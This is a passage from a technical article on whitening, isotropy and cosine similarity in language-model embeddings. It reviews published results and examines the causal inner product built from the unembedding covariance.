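and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After whitening, the sample has variance 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. To build W, write the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances. Then W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ rotates each vector onto the principal components and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation.

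The table shows the cosine of three pairs of vectors after each correction. Each pair comes from a set with a different fault. The offset set has mean (10, 0) and equal variances. The stretched set has mean zero and variances of 100 and 1. The correlated set has mean zero, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between its coordinates.

| Correction | Offset set: (11, 1) and (11, −1) | Stretched set: (6, 1) and (6, −1) | Correlated set: (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
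|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Centring | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Removing the top component | no single top component | −1 | −1 |
| Standardising | 0 | −0.47 | 0 |
| Whitening | 0 | −0.47 | −0.9 |

In the stretched set, the raw cosine is (36 − 1)/(36 + 1) = 0.95. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 gives (0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1), whose cosine is (0.36 − 1)/(0.36 + 1) = −0.47. The value of 6 is only 0.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the agreement in the first coordinate counts for less than the disagreement in the second. Removing the top component deletes the agreement, and the cosine becomes exactly −1 because only one dimension is left. The effect would be much milder in 768 dimensions.

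In the correlated set, the principal components are (1, 1), with variance 1.9, and (1, −1), with variance 0.1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree along the first of these and are opposite along the second, and the two effects cancel to give a raw cosine of 0. Whitening divides the agreement by 1.9 and the opposition by 0.1, so the cosine becomes

(1/1.9 − 1/0.1) / (1/1.9 + 1/0.1) = −0.9.

Standardising changes nothing here, because both variances are already 1. Whitening can create similarity as well as remove it. If the second vector were (0, −1), whitening would raise the cosine from 0 to +0.9.

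### PCA and ZCA whitening

Many different matrices satisfy WΣWᵀ = I. Rotating whitened vectors leaves them whitened, as Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, point out, so any rotation of a valid W is also valid. The formula above, W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, is PCA whitening, named after principal component analysis. ZCA whitening (zero-phase component analysis) then rotates the result back to the original axes:

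W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ

PCA whitening turns the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the correlated set into (0.51, 2.24) and (0.51, −2.24), while ZCA whitening turns them into (1.94, −1.22) and (−1.22, 1.94). In both cases, the cosine between the two whitened vectors is −0.9.

This holds in general. Solving WΣWᵀ = I for Σ and inverting gives Σ⁻¹ = WᵀW. For two centred vectors a and b, the dot product after whitening is therefore

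(Wa)ᵀ(Wb) = aᵀWᵀWb = aᵀΣ⁻¹b.

The right-hand side doesn't contain W. Every form of whitening with the same covariance matrix gives the same dot products, lengths and cosines.

The choice still matters for anything that treats coordinates separately. *WhitenedCSE* (Zhuo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) whitens small batches of vectors during training. It uses ZCA because PCA axes can swap places from one batch to the next, which can stop training from converging.

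The choice of rotation also matters for interpreting single coordinates. Yamagiwa and colleagues rotated whitened word vectors with independent component analysis (ICA), which makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. The word "ferrari" then had large values on two of the 300 axes, one for cars and one for Italian things. In a test of whether the top words on each axis belong together, ICA scored 1.57, PCA 1.13 and ZCA 1.04, where higher is better, although all three versions have identical cosines. The result also means that whitened vectors, though they have equal variance in every direction, keep a good deal of structure that the covariance matrix does not describe.

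### Results on word and sentence similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections on 4,577 word pairs from four sets of human similarity ratings. Standardising worked best, improving the match with the ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, usually helped but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, but no number of components gave a significant gain in GPT-2's last layer. Standardising may have worked better because it rescales all 768 coordinates, while all-but-the-top leaves the remaining components as uneven as before.

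They also tried replacing each vector's entries with their ranks and correlating the ranks, which needs no sample statistics. XLNet's extreme value of 180 would get the top rank, one above the next largest entry. Ranking improved the match in all layers of all models, though often by less than standardising.

After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning, but Timkey and van Schijndel attribute much of this apparent loss to rogue dimensions. They did not test full whitening.

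Most of the evidence on whitening comes from sentence similarity tasks. In the STS Benchmark (STS-B), people rated pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 for similarity in meaning. Researchers make one vector per sentence, usually by averaging its token vectors, and compute the cosine between the two vectors in each pair. They report the rank correlation between these cosines and the ratings, multiplied by 100.

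Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, raised BERT's score on STS-B from 59.0 to 68.2 by whitening with a mean and covariance estimated from a separate collection of sentences. Estimating both from the STS-B sentences themselves, without using the ratings, raised the score to 71.3. The higher score is a fair guide for a search engine with a fixed collection of documents, but the lower one is a better guide for new text. BERT-flow, an earlier method that trains a neural network to spread the vectors evenly, scored 58.6 and 70.7 in the same two settings, so whitening did at least as well with a linear transformation.

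*WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on four models and seven datasets of sentence pairs, including SICK, which has ratings of how related the two sentences in each pair are.

| Model | Seven-set average, raw | Seven-set average, whitened | SICK, raw | SICK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa | 59.5 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
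| DistilBERT | 64.1 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| LaBSE | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.3 |

Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which is true of the averages, but whitening lowered the SICK score of all four models. Su and colleagues' SICK score also fell, from 63.8 to 60.6 with SICK's own covariance and to 63.6 with the covariance from other sentences. When they used the covariance from other sentences and kept only the 109 principal components with the highest variance, the score rose to 66.5, so the low-variance directions seem to have caused at least part of the drop.

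Whitening barely changed the average for LaBSE, which had already learned to place matching sentences close together because its training included ranking candidate translations. SBERT, a BERT model trained further for sentence comparison, also gained little in Su and colleagues' tests, rising from 77.6 to 78.7 on STS-B with the outside covariance. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening helped BERT and LLaMA on sentence similarity but hurt a small embedding model from OpenAI and models trained with a method called AnglE. They conjecture that whitening works only before such fine-tuning, though SBERT's small gains contradict a strict version of this.

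A likely reason is that fine-tuning often has the same effect as whitening. Contrastive training, for example, pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes those of other sentences apart, which spreads out the whole set. Zhuo and colleagues list average scores on seven test sets of 56.7 for raw BERT, 66.3 for whitened BERT and 76.3 for SimCSE, a contrastively trained BERT. Whitening therefore closes about half of the gap between raw BERT and SimCSE without any training.

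They also combined the two methods by splitting the coordinates into random groups during contrastive training and whitening each group separately. Repeating this with new groups gave several versions of each sentence's vector, which the model learned to match. The average rose to 78.8, though some of this gain came from the extra versions of each sentence rather than from the even spread.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

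Centring 768 coordinates requires estimating 768 means, and standardising also requires 768 standard deviations. Whitening needs a much larger sample than either because it requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

The formula fails outright if the sample has no more vectors than coordinates. After centring, N vectors span at most N − 1 dimensions, so the estimated variance in the remaining directions is 0, and whitening can't divide by 0. Forooghi and colleagues' comparison of linear classifiers trained on raw and whitened sentence vectors may show the effect. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, but one dataset had only 3,777 sentences, so at least 320 directions had an estimated variance of 0 if the covariance came from those sentences alone. Whitening cut the accuracy from 90.4% to 60.8% on that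 dataset, and from 87.1% to 75.9% on a dataset of 10,664 sentences. With BERT, which has 768 coordinates, accuracy fell by only 4.0 and 2.2 points on the same two datasets.

Forooghi and colleagues note that the loss grows with the number of coordinates. A shortage of samples would explain this, but they did not vary the sample size to check. One dataset seems not to fit this explanation, since LLaMA lost only 5 points on it with just 1,513 samples, but its score fell to 66.8%, roughly what a classifier would get there by always giving the same answer.

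Having more vectors than coordinates is not enough either. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction, so that the vectors need no correction. With N samples in d dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will spread over the range from

(1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))².

For 10,664 samples and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variances range from 0.14 to 2.62. Whitening with these estimates gives the sample equal variance in every direction, but new vectors would have about 18 times as much variance in some directions as in others. With 100,000 samples and 768 dimensions, the range narrows to 0.83 to 1.18. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens are equivalent to fewer than 100,000 independent samples.

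When there are more vectors than coordinates, whitening guarantees an IsoScore near 1 on the vectors used to estimate the covariance, so that score is not evidence of success.

Directions with tiny variance can cause trouble even when the covariance is estimated perfectly, because after whitening every direction contributes equally to the average squared length. In the activations with 8,192 coordinates from the first section, fewer than 100 directions carry most of the variance. After full whitening, 100 directions would supply 1.2% of the average squared length and the other 8,092 the rest. This is useful if the low-variance directions hold real distinctions, but if they mostly hold noise, the noise will outweigh the signal.

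Truncation keeps only the first k coordinates after PCA whitening. It deletes the directions with the smallest variance, whereas all-but-the-top deletes those with the largest. Su and colleagues found that keeping about a third of the dimensions worked well on most test sets, and the shorter vectors also make search faster. But for BERT with the covariance estimated from outside data, the best k ranged from 109 to 759 out of 768 across the seven test sets. They found these values by comparing test scores, so a user would need some rated pairs to choose k.

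Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with an even one:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + αsI,

where s is the average variance and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is full whitening, and at α = 1 it only centres the vectors, apart from a change of scale. Take three directions with variances 100, 1 and 0.0001. Full whitening stretches the third direction 100 times as much as the second. The average variance is 33.7, so with α = 0.01 the three variances become 99.3, 1.33 and 0.34, and whitening stretches the third direction only about twice as much as the second. A small α mostly affects the tiny variances and leaves the large ones almost unchanged.

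The remaining remedy is to whiten groups of coordinates separately, as Zhuo and colleagues do because their training batches are too small to estimate a full covariance matrix. Standardising is the extreme case, with one coordinate per group. Group whitening ignores correlations between groups, so Zhuo and colleagues shuffle the coordinates each time.

### Counting each word once or by frequency

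Means and covariances are averages, and their weights can greatly change the result. For vectors computed from running text, each occurrence of a word counts once, so "the" has about 6% of the total weight. A vocabulary table has one vector per word, so the usual formulas give "the" and "isotropy" equal weight.

Yokoi and colleagues argue that this confuses word types with word tokens. A type is a distinct word, and a token, in this sense, is one occurrence of it in a text. When they sampled 50 words from the vocabulary, they got mostly rare ones, such as "scintillation" and "rubato". A sample of 50 words from running text included "the" several times. Zipfian whitening, named after the law that describes how unequal word frequencies are, keeps the usual procedure but weights each word vector w by the word's frequency p(w):

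μ_p = Σ p(w) w

Σ_p = Σ p(w) (w − μ_p)(w − μ_p)ᵀ

Both sums run over the vocabulary.

The previous section had an example with 90 rare words at −1 on a line and 10 common words at +9. If each word counts once, the mean is 0 and the variance is 9, so whitening puts the rare words at −0.33 and the common words at +3. If the common words make up 90% of all text and each word is weighted by its frequency, the mean is 8 and the variance is again 9, so whitening puts the rare words at −3 and the common words at +0.33. The vectors of the rare words are now nine times as long as those of the common words, whereas with equal weights they were one ninth as long. If a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, the longest vectors contribute most to it, and a rare word like "isotropy" is usually more informative about a sentence's topic than "the" is.

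The difference was large on STS-B:

| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring, each word counted once | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, weighted by frequency | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Whitening, each word counted once | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Whitening, weighted by frequency | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Whitening slightly lowered word2vec's score when each word counted once, but raised it by almost 10 points when words were weighted by frequency. Yokoi and colleagues got even better scores when they took the frequencies from the test sentences, a small advantage similar to the one Su and colleagues had from using the test set's covariance.

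For BERT and RoBERTa, ordinary whitening over running text weights words by frequency. To test whether this matters, Yokoi and colleagues undid the weighting by scaling each vector down according to how often its word occurs. On STS-B, BERT scored 63.8 without whitening, 64.9 with ordinary whitening and 60.5 with the frequency weighting undone. RoBERTa scored 60.8, 65.6 and 61.3 respectively. Estimating the unembedding covariance involves the same choice of weights, and the usual estimate counts each vocabulary token once.

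### Is more isotropy better?

Whitening improved results on sentence similarity, which led some researchers to treat isotropy as a goal for the models themselves. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, using three methods applied during fine-tuning. The first, proposed by Gao and colleagues, penalises high cosines between output vectors. The second, spectrum control, penalises an output matrix whose variance is concentrated in a few directions. The third is a neural network that maps the vectors to an even distribution.

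On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, they compared the adjusted versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with the ordinary ones. Only two of about 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, and chance alone would produce two or three at their 5% threshold.

In translation, spectrum control raised the isotropy score of a multilingual model from 0.88 to 1.00, but the BLEU score fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. The cosine penalty changed neither isotropy nor BLEU by much. In summarisation, spectrum control again increased isotropy and slightly lowered quality.

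Ding and colleagues advise against adjusting isotropy to improve performance. They suggest that transformers do not need the adjustment because their vectors are already evenly spread within local clusters. But the harm may come from spectrum control, because the models trained with it gave the same answer to every question on two GLUE tasks, which looks more like failed training than an effect of isotropy. The method of Yu and colleagues in the previous section more than doubled a model's partition score without changing its overall perplexity, so a more even spread does not have to hurt performance.

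These negative results are compatible with the gains on sentence similarity. A transformer multiplies its vectors by learned matrices, which can amplify a low-variance direction and suppress a high-variance one. Cosine similarity has no such matrices, so uneven variances affect it directly.

Whitening can remove the differences one wants to measure, even with cosine similarity. Suppose vectors with 768 coordinates fall into two classes, centred at +10 and −10 on the first coordinate, with variance 1 in every direction within each class. Two vectors from the same class have an average cosine of 100/868 = 0.12, and two from different classes have −0.12. Random variation is about 0.04, so cosine separates the classes well. The first coordinate has a total variance of 101, so whitening divides it by about 10. The average cosines become 0.001 and −0.001, a difference much smaller than the random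 variation. A linear classifier could still separate the classes with enough data, because whitening is invertible.

High variance can come from punctuation and token position, which one would like to discount, or from the distinctions one cares about, and the covariance matrix doesn't separate the two. This is one reason for the conflict between isotropy and clusters that Mickus and colleagues reported.

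Forooghi and colleagues' classification results are consistent with this. Whitening raised LLaMA-2's IsoScore from near 0 to near 1, but its average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 81.4% to 66.4%. BERT's fall, from 79.5% to 76.3%, is better evidence that whitening itself can hurt, because estimation error is less of a concern with its 768 coordinates. Forooghi and colleagues report losses for every model and dataset, but their table includes one gain, from 82.7% to 82.8%.

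The strongest evidence in favour of isotropy comes from Yokoi and colleagues. They scored raw and corrected versions of three sets of word vectors for evenness and correlated these scores with performance on STS-B. The correlation was about 0 for IsoScore, −0.07 for average cosine and 0.90 for a score based on frequency-weighted variances. (Their text cites 0.83, apparently for the same comparison.) If the corrected versions include Zipfian whitening, part of this correlation is built in, because that method maximises the frequency-weighted score by construction and also does best on the task. The result still shows that a measure of isotropy can look useless only because it weights words wrongly.

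Whitening also lacks a good theoretical justification. Su and colleagues correctly argue that the coordinate formula for cosine is valid only in an orthonormal basis, whose axes are at right angles and have equal units. They then assume that evenly spread vectors come from such a basis and that uneven ones need whitening. This does not follow, because the stretched set in the table above has uneven variances in an orthonormal basis. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which whitens sentence vectors to choose training examples for language models, still gives much the same rationale.

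How evenly embeddings are spread depends on the sample of texts as much as on the model. A different corpus would give a different covariance, and so different cosines between the same two vectors after whitening. Park and colleagues instead start from how changing a concept affects the model's output probabilities, which leads them to whiten with the unembedding covariance. This covariance does not depend on any corpus.

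## Deriving the causal inner product from the unembedding covariance

Park and colleagues start from a problem with the raw vectors, which the corrections in the previous section take as given. A model's predictions depend only on dot products between context vectors and unembedding vectors, and many different sets of vectors have the same dot products. Two models can therefore make identical predictions but have very different angles between their unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues look for an inner product (a generalised dot product that defines lengths and angles) that reflects how concepts vary in language, regardless of which set of vectors training produced.

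### Same predictions, different angles

Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace the vectors of a model by

γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + β and λ′(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new score of token y is

λ′(x)ᵀγ′(y) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹Aγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and every probability stays the same.

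Suppose model 1 has four tokens, "king", "queen" and their French translations "roi" and "reine". Model 2 comes from model 1 through

A = [1 1; 0 1] (first row 1 1, second row 0 1) and β = (2, 1).

A text with the context vector (−1, −2) in model 1 then has the context vector (−1, −1) in model 2.

| Token | Vector in model 1 | Score | Vector in model 2 | Score | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
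| king | (−1, −1) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.865 |
| queen | (1, −1) | 1 | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.117 |
| roi | (−1, 1) | −1 | (2, 2) | −4 | 0.016 |
| reine | (1, 1) | −3 | (4, 2) | −6 | 0.002 |

In model 1, the difference between "queen" and "king" is (2, 0) and the difference between "roi" and "king" is (0, 2), so the gender and language directions are at right angles. In model 2, the same differences are (2, 0) and (2, 2), with a cosine of 0.71. The unembedding vectors have an IsoScore of 1 in model 1 and 0.29 in model 2. Both models make the same predictions on every text, so the predictions determine neither the angle between the two directions nor how isotropic the vectors are.

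### Concepts that vary freely at right angles

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by its effect on concepts. They define a concept as something one can change in isolation, such as gender from male to female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word can't be in both French and Russian.

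A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. If a symmetric positive definite matrix M represents the inner product, this means aᵀMb = 0 for every such pair of concept directions a and b.

A causal inner product is useful for steering. Adding a vector s to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the dot product of s with the difference between their unembedding vectors. A good steering vector for gender should have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of 0 with the direction of every concept separable from gender. If M is a causal inner product and a is the gender direction, s = Ma has this property. In model 2, adding the gender direction (2, 0) would raise the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 4. Adding (2, −2) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over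 "king" by 4 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Park and colleagues use such vectors to push LLaMA-2 from "king" towards "queen".

### From uncorrelated scores to the inverse covariance

Park and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate M from the directions of thousands of concepts, so they instead make an assumption about the vocabulary that relates M to an easily computed matrix.

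Let w₁, …, w_d be the directions of d mutually separable concepts that together span the space, each scaled so that wᵢᵀMwᵢ = 1, and let G be the matrix with these directions as columns. Since different concepts are orthogonal under M,

GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The steering vector for concept i is Mwᵢ, and it changes the score of token y by wᵢᵀMγ(y). The assumption is that, for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, these score changes are uncorrelated between separable concepts. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In matrix form, the covariances between the score changes make up a diagonal matrix, which Park and colleagues write as D⁻¹:

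GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹.

The first equation also gives GᵀM = G⁻¹. Substituting this on both sides leaves

Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹, and so

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Park and colleagues use the inverse unembedding covariance, Cov(γ)⁻¹, to define the inner product in all their experiments. The inner product of two concept directions a and b is then aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b, and whitened cosine is the cosine computed from it.

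The four tokens of model 2 have the covariance matrix [2 1; 1 1], with inverse [1 −1; −1 2]. Multiplying this inverse by the language direction (2, 2) gives (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender direction (2, 0) is 0. The whitened cosine in model 2 is therefore 0, as it is in model 1, where the covariance is the identity and whitening changes nothing.

### One free number per concept

The assumptions do not imply D = I. In 4,096 dimensions, a symmetric matrix M has 8,390,656 independent entries, and making 4,096 concept directions orthogonal imposes 8,386,560 conditions. The remaining 4,096 free numbers are the diagonal entries of D, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them.

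Each number sets the length of one concept direction relative to the others. In model 2, for example, the matrix [1 −1; −1 10] also makes gender and language orthogonal, but it makes the language direction three times as long as the gender direction. The changes from "king" to "reine" and from "queen" to "roi" both go from English to French, but they change gender in opposite directions. Their cosine is 0 with D = I and 0.8 with the alternative matrix. So every valid D gives a cosine of 0 between separable concepts from the basis, but other cosines, such as those between related verb forms, depend on the choice of D, which nobody has justified.

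D = I also scales every concept so that its score changes have a variance of 1 over the vocabulary. Suppose one concept splits the vocabulary in half and another, separable from it, marks 1% of the tokens. Under the estimated inner product, switching the first has length 2 and switching the second has length 10. A word pair that differs in both would have a cosine of 0.98 with the rarer concept and only 0.20 with the more common one. D = I therefore gives the most weight to distinctions that few tokens make, which causal separability does not require.

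Cov(γ)⁻¹ is a practical choice because computing it requires no knowledge of any concept. If the diagonal entries of D were not all equal, one would first have to know the concept directions, which Park and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The ordinary dot product is also a causal inner product if the d concept directions are orthogonal in the raw space and lie along the principal components of Cov(γ), as they do in model 1.

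### Checking the premises

Any d linearly independent directions are orthogonal under the matrix (GGᵀ)⁻¹, where G has those directions as its columns, so requiring orthogonality for up to d such concepts excludes no model. No inner product can make more than d concepts orthogonal if they are all separable from one another, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. An exact causal inner product therefore can't exist in LLaMA-2 if the model represents more than 4,096 such concepts.

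The theorem also needs d mutually separable concepts, and Park and colleagues test 27, many of which aren't separable. The first ten are all changes of verb form or part of speech, such as "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted". Taken literally, the definition of separability excludes even many pairs that seem unrelated, because some combinations have no word. For example, no token is both the name of a capital city and the past tense of a verb.

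Another premise is that word pairs for one concept differ along the same direction. Park and colleagues found this approximately true for 26 of their 27 concepts, with the change from a thing to its part ("bus" to "seats") as the exception. They estimate each direction from 4 to 63 pairs and can only use single-token words. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no unembedding vector. The French word "est" is also a piece of English words such as "estuary", so the same vector is used for both. Both problems add noise to the estimated directions.

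Missing words also affect whether the assumption of uncorrelated scores holds. If "reine" were not a single token, the vocabulary would contain only "king", "queen" and "roi", so its only French token would be male. The covariance of these three vectors gives gender and language a whitened cosine of 0.5 in both models. The steering vector for gender would then raise the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by half as much as those of "queen" over "king". One missing token hardly matters among 32,000, but a systematic gap, such as a vocabulary in which only common English words have feminine forms, would have the same effect on a larger scale.

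The assumption applies to words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Park and colleagues note that separable concepts may well be correlated in words drawn from natural text, as in the first section's example of French texts. But most tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary are neither masculine nor feminine, so whether the scores are uncorrelated under a uniform draw depends mainly on word pieces, numbers and punctuation, for which "male or female" has no clear meaning.

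Park and colleagues ran a check of the assumption after choosing D = I. They plotted the score changes from the gender and English-to-French steering vectors for all 32,000 tokens and found no correlation, whereas two related verb concepts were correlated. But this test adds no evidence beyond the whitened cosines themselves. With steering vectors Cov(γ)⁻¹a and Cov(γ)⁻¹b, the covariance of the score changes is

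aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹b = aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b,

which is the inner product of the two concept directions. Their correlation is the whitened cosine, so a plot without correlation and a whitened cosine of 0 are the same finding. An independent test would need steering vectors from pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, which Park and colleagues say are hard to find.

### Whitening one space stretches the other

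The estimated inner product is the ordinary dot product of the unembedding vectors after whitening them with A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2). *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the method to concepts in several languages, states the transform in this form. To keep the predictions the same, the context vectors must be multiplied by A⁻ᵀ = Cov(γ)^(+1/2). Along directions with high unembedding variance, these transforms therefore shrink the unembedding vectors and stretch the context vectors.

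For example, if the unembedding variances are 100 and 1, the context vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98. So the transform that makes unembedding vectors isotropic can make context vectors much less isotropic.

The inner product of two context vectors after the transform is λ₁ᵀCov(γ)λ₂, which is the covariance over the vocabulary of the scores that the two contexts give to each token. Their cosine is the correlation between the two lists of scores, so two context vectors are similar if they raise and lower the scores of the same tokens. In the third section's toy example, a coordinate with the value 100 in every context vector dominated the raw cosine but had the same entry in every unembedding vector. Its unembedding variance is 0, so it does not contribute to this correlation. A last-layer outlier dimension that raises the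 score of "the" does contribute, because its unembedding entries differ between tokens.

Whitening with the activation covariance Σ does the opposite, dividing context vectors by their own standard deviations. The two methods are easy to confuse because both use an inverse covariance.

| | Causal inner product | Activation whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | Cov(γ), unembedding vectors over the vocabulary | Σ, context vectors or intermediate activations over a corpus |
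| Factor for unembedding vectors and probes | Cov(γ)^(−1/2) | Σ^(+1/2) |
| Factor for context vectors or activations | Cov(γ)^(+1/2) | Σ^(−1/2) |
| Evenly spread afterwards | unembedding vectors | context vectors or activations |
| Inner product of two probes or concept directions | aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b | aᵀΣb |
| Inner product of two differences between activations | uᵀCov(γ)v | uᵀΣ⁻¹v |
| What the inverse matrix does | turns a concept direction into a steering vector | turns a difference of averages into a probe |
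| Needs text | no | yes |

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a "whitened cosine" of the second kind, between a reasoning direction and a safety direction in each layer. It falls from 0.47 in layer 0 to about −0.2 in the later layers. Each layer's covariance is estimated from 600 prompts, with 0.001 added to every variance. Without this constant, at most 599 independent directions would have nonzero estimated variance, so the cosines may depend heavily on it. They are not comparable with the whitened cosines of Park and colleagues.

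*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) introduces the causal inner product, which uses the inverse covariance of the unembeddings, but finds directions for attributes such as "can fly" using the inverse covariance of the hidden states. Xiong multiplies this second matrix by the difference between the average hidden states of objects with and without the attribute. This gives the probe Xiong needs for classifying objects, but its calculation doesn't involve the causal inner product.

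The relation between the two spaces may also explain a seemingly surprising result in *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), which measured where concept directions lie among the principal components of the unembedding covariance. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly along high-variance components. Differences between final-layer activations for the same kind of word pairs leaned towards low-variance components in all 17 models tested, and did so more than random directions in 13 of them. Acharya et al. conclude that transformers rotate meaning into low-variance regions of the space.

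The formula for steering vectors predicts the same shift. Suppose a concept direction is (3, 1) along components with variances 4 and 1, so 90% of its squared length is in the high-variance component. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives (0.75, 1), which has 36% there. If activation differences approximate steering vectors, they should lean towards the low-variance components. The result is weak support for the theory, because other explanations would also predict this lean, and in four models it was no greater than chance.

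### Why invariance does not select one covariance

Under γ′ = Aγ + β, the unembedding covariance becomes ACov(γ)Aᵀ, and concept directions a and b become Aa and Ab. The estimated inner product is then

(Aa)ᵀ(ACov(γ)Aᵀ)⁻¹(Ab) = aᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹A⁻¹Ab = aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b.

So the whitened cosine has an advantage over the ordinary cosine, because it is the same in every set of vectors that gives the same predictions.

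Many other inner products are also invariant, because the calculation works for any token weights that don't depend on the coordinates. Suppose half of a corpus is in English and mentions "king" four times as often as "queen", and the other half is in French and mentions "reine" four times as often as "roi". Weighting the four tokens by these frequencies gives gender and language a whitened cosine of −0.6 in both models, instead of 0. Both estimates are invariant, but only the unweighted one makes the concepts orthogonal. The only reason to prefer it is the assumption that tokens are drawn uniformly. The expression aᵀΣb from the table is also invariant, since it is the covariance of two probes' outputs over a corpus.

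Acharya and colleagues computed the covariance in eight ways to see how much the choice matters. They measured how strongly the activation directions lean towards low variance, where 0 means no lean and more negative values mean a stronger one. The average over the 17 models was about −0.27 for the full vocabulary, whether centred or not, and −0.37 for a centred covariance weighted by word frequency in a subset of the vocabulary. The sign never changed, but frequency weighting had a much larger effect than centring.

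Two common shortcuts break the invariance. One is to skip the centring, as Acharya and colleagues do in most of their work. The uncentred version depends on β, which has no effect on the predictions of an untied model. It gives a cosine between gender and language of −0.5 for model 2 and 0 for model 1. Skipping the centring changes the covariance along only one direction out of thousands, which fits their finding that it made little difference.

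The other shortcut is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, τI, to the covariance, as shrinkage does. A change of coordinates transforms Cov(γ) but not τI, so the result depends on the coordinates again. A large τ can also cancel the whitening. Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening with Cov(γ) helps map concept vectors between languages, across 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening followed by a rotation beat a rotation alone in 50.3% of the comparisons, and in 51.0% when they replaced the principal components of Cov(γ) with random directions and kept the variances. They conclude that the directions of the covariance carry no useful information for this task.

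But they used τ = 0.1 in that test. One of their models, Llama-3.2-1B, has unembedding vectors with 2,048 coordinates and a length of about 1, judging by the figures in the second section. The average squared size per direction is therefore around 0.0005, about 200 times smaller than τ. Unless they rescaled the matrix first, whitening changed almost nothing in that model, so the real and random versions had to agree.

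A different weighting comes from measuring how much a change in the context vector alters the predictions. For a small change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about

½ δᵀCov_λ(γ)δ,

where Cov_λ(γ) weights each token by its probability in that context. In the first section's toy model, with the text "Long live the", this weighted variance is 0.05 for the first coordinate and 0.20 for the second, so the second matters about four times as much. With equal weights the variances are 0.89 and 0.22, and the first coordinate matters four times as much. The equal weighting is correct only where the model gives every token the same probability, which is at the context vector 0. The final normalisation in LLaMA-2 never produces that vector.

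Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) build on this way of measuring distance in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, but argue that no single flat geometry is enough. All of them except Nief proposed the causal inner product. Their evidence is that two natural ways of going halfway between two contexts give different results. Averaging the context vectors favours outputs that fit both contexts, so in an image model the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures of a black-and-white dog. Averaging the expected unembedding vectors instead mixes the two sets of predictions, so pictures of black dogs and of white dogs both stay likely. With a single inner product for all contexts, the two midpoints would be the same. On this view, Cov(γ)⁻¹ is at best a fixed approximation to an inner product that changes with the context.

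### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

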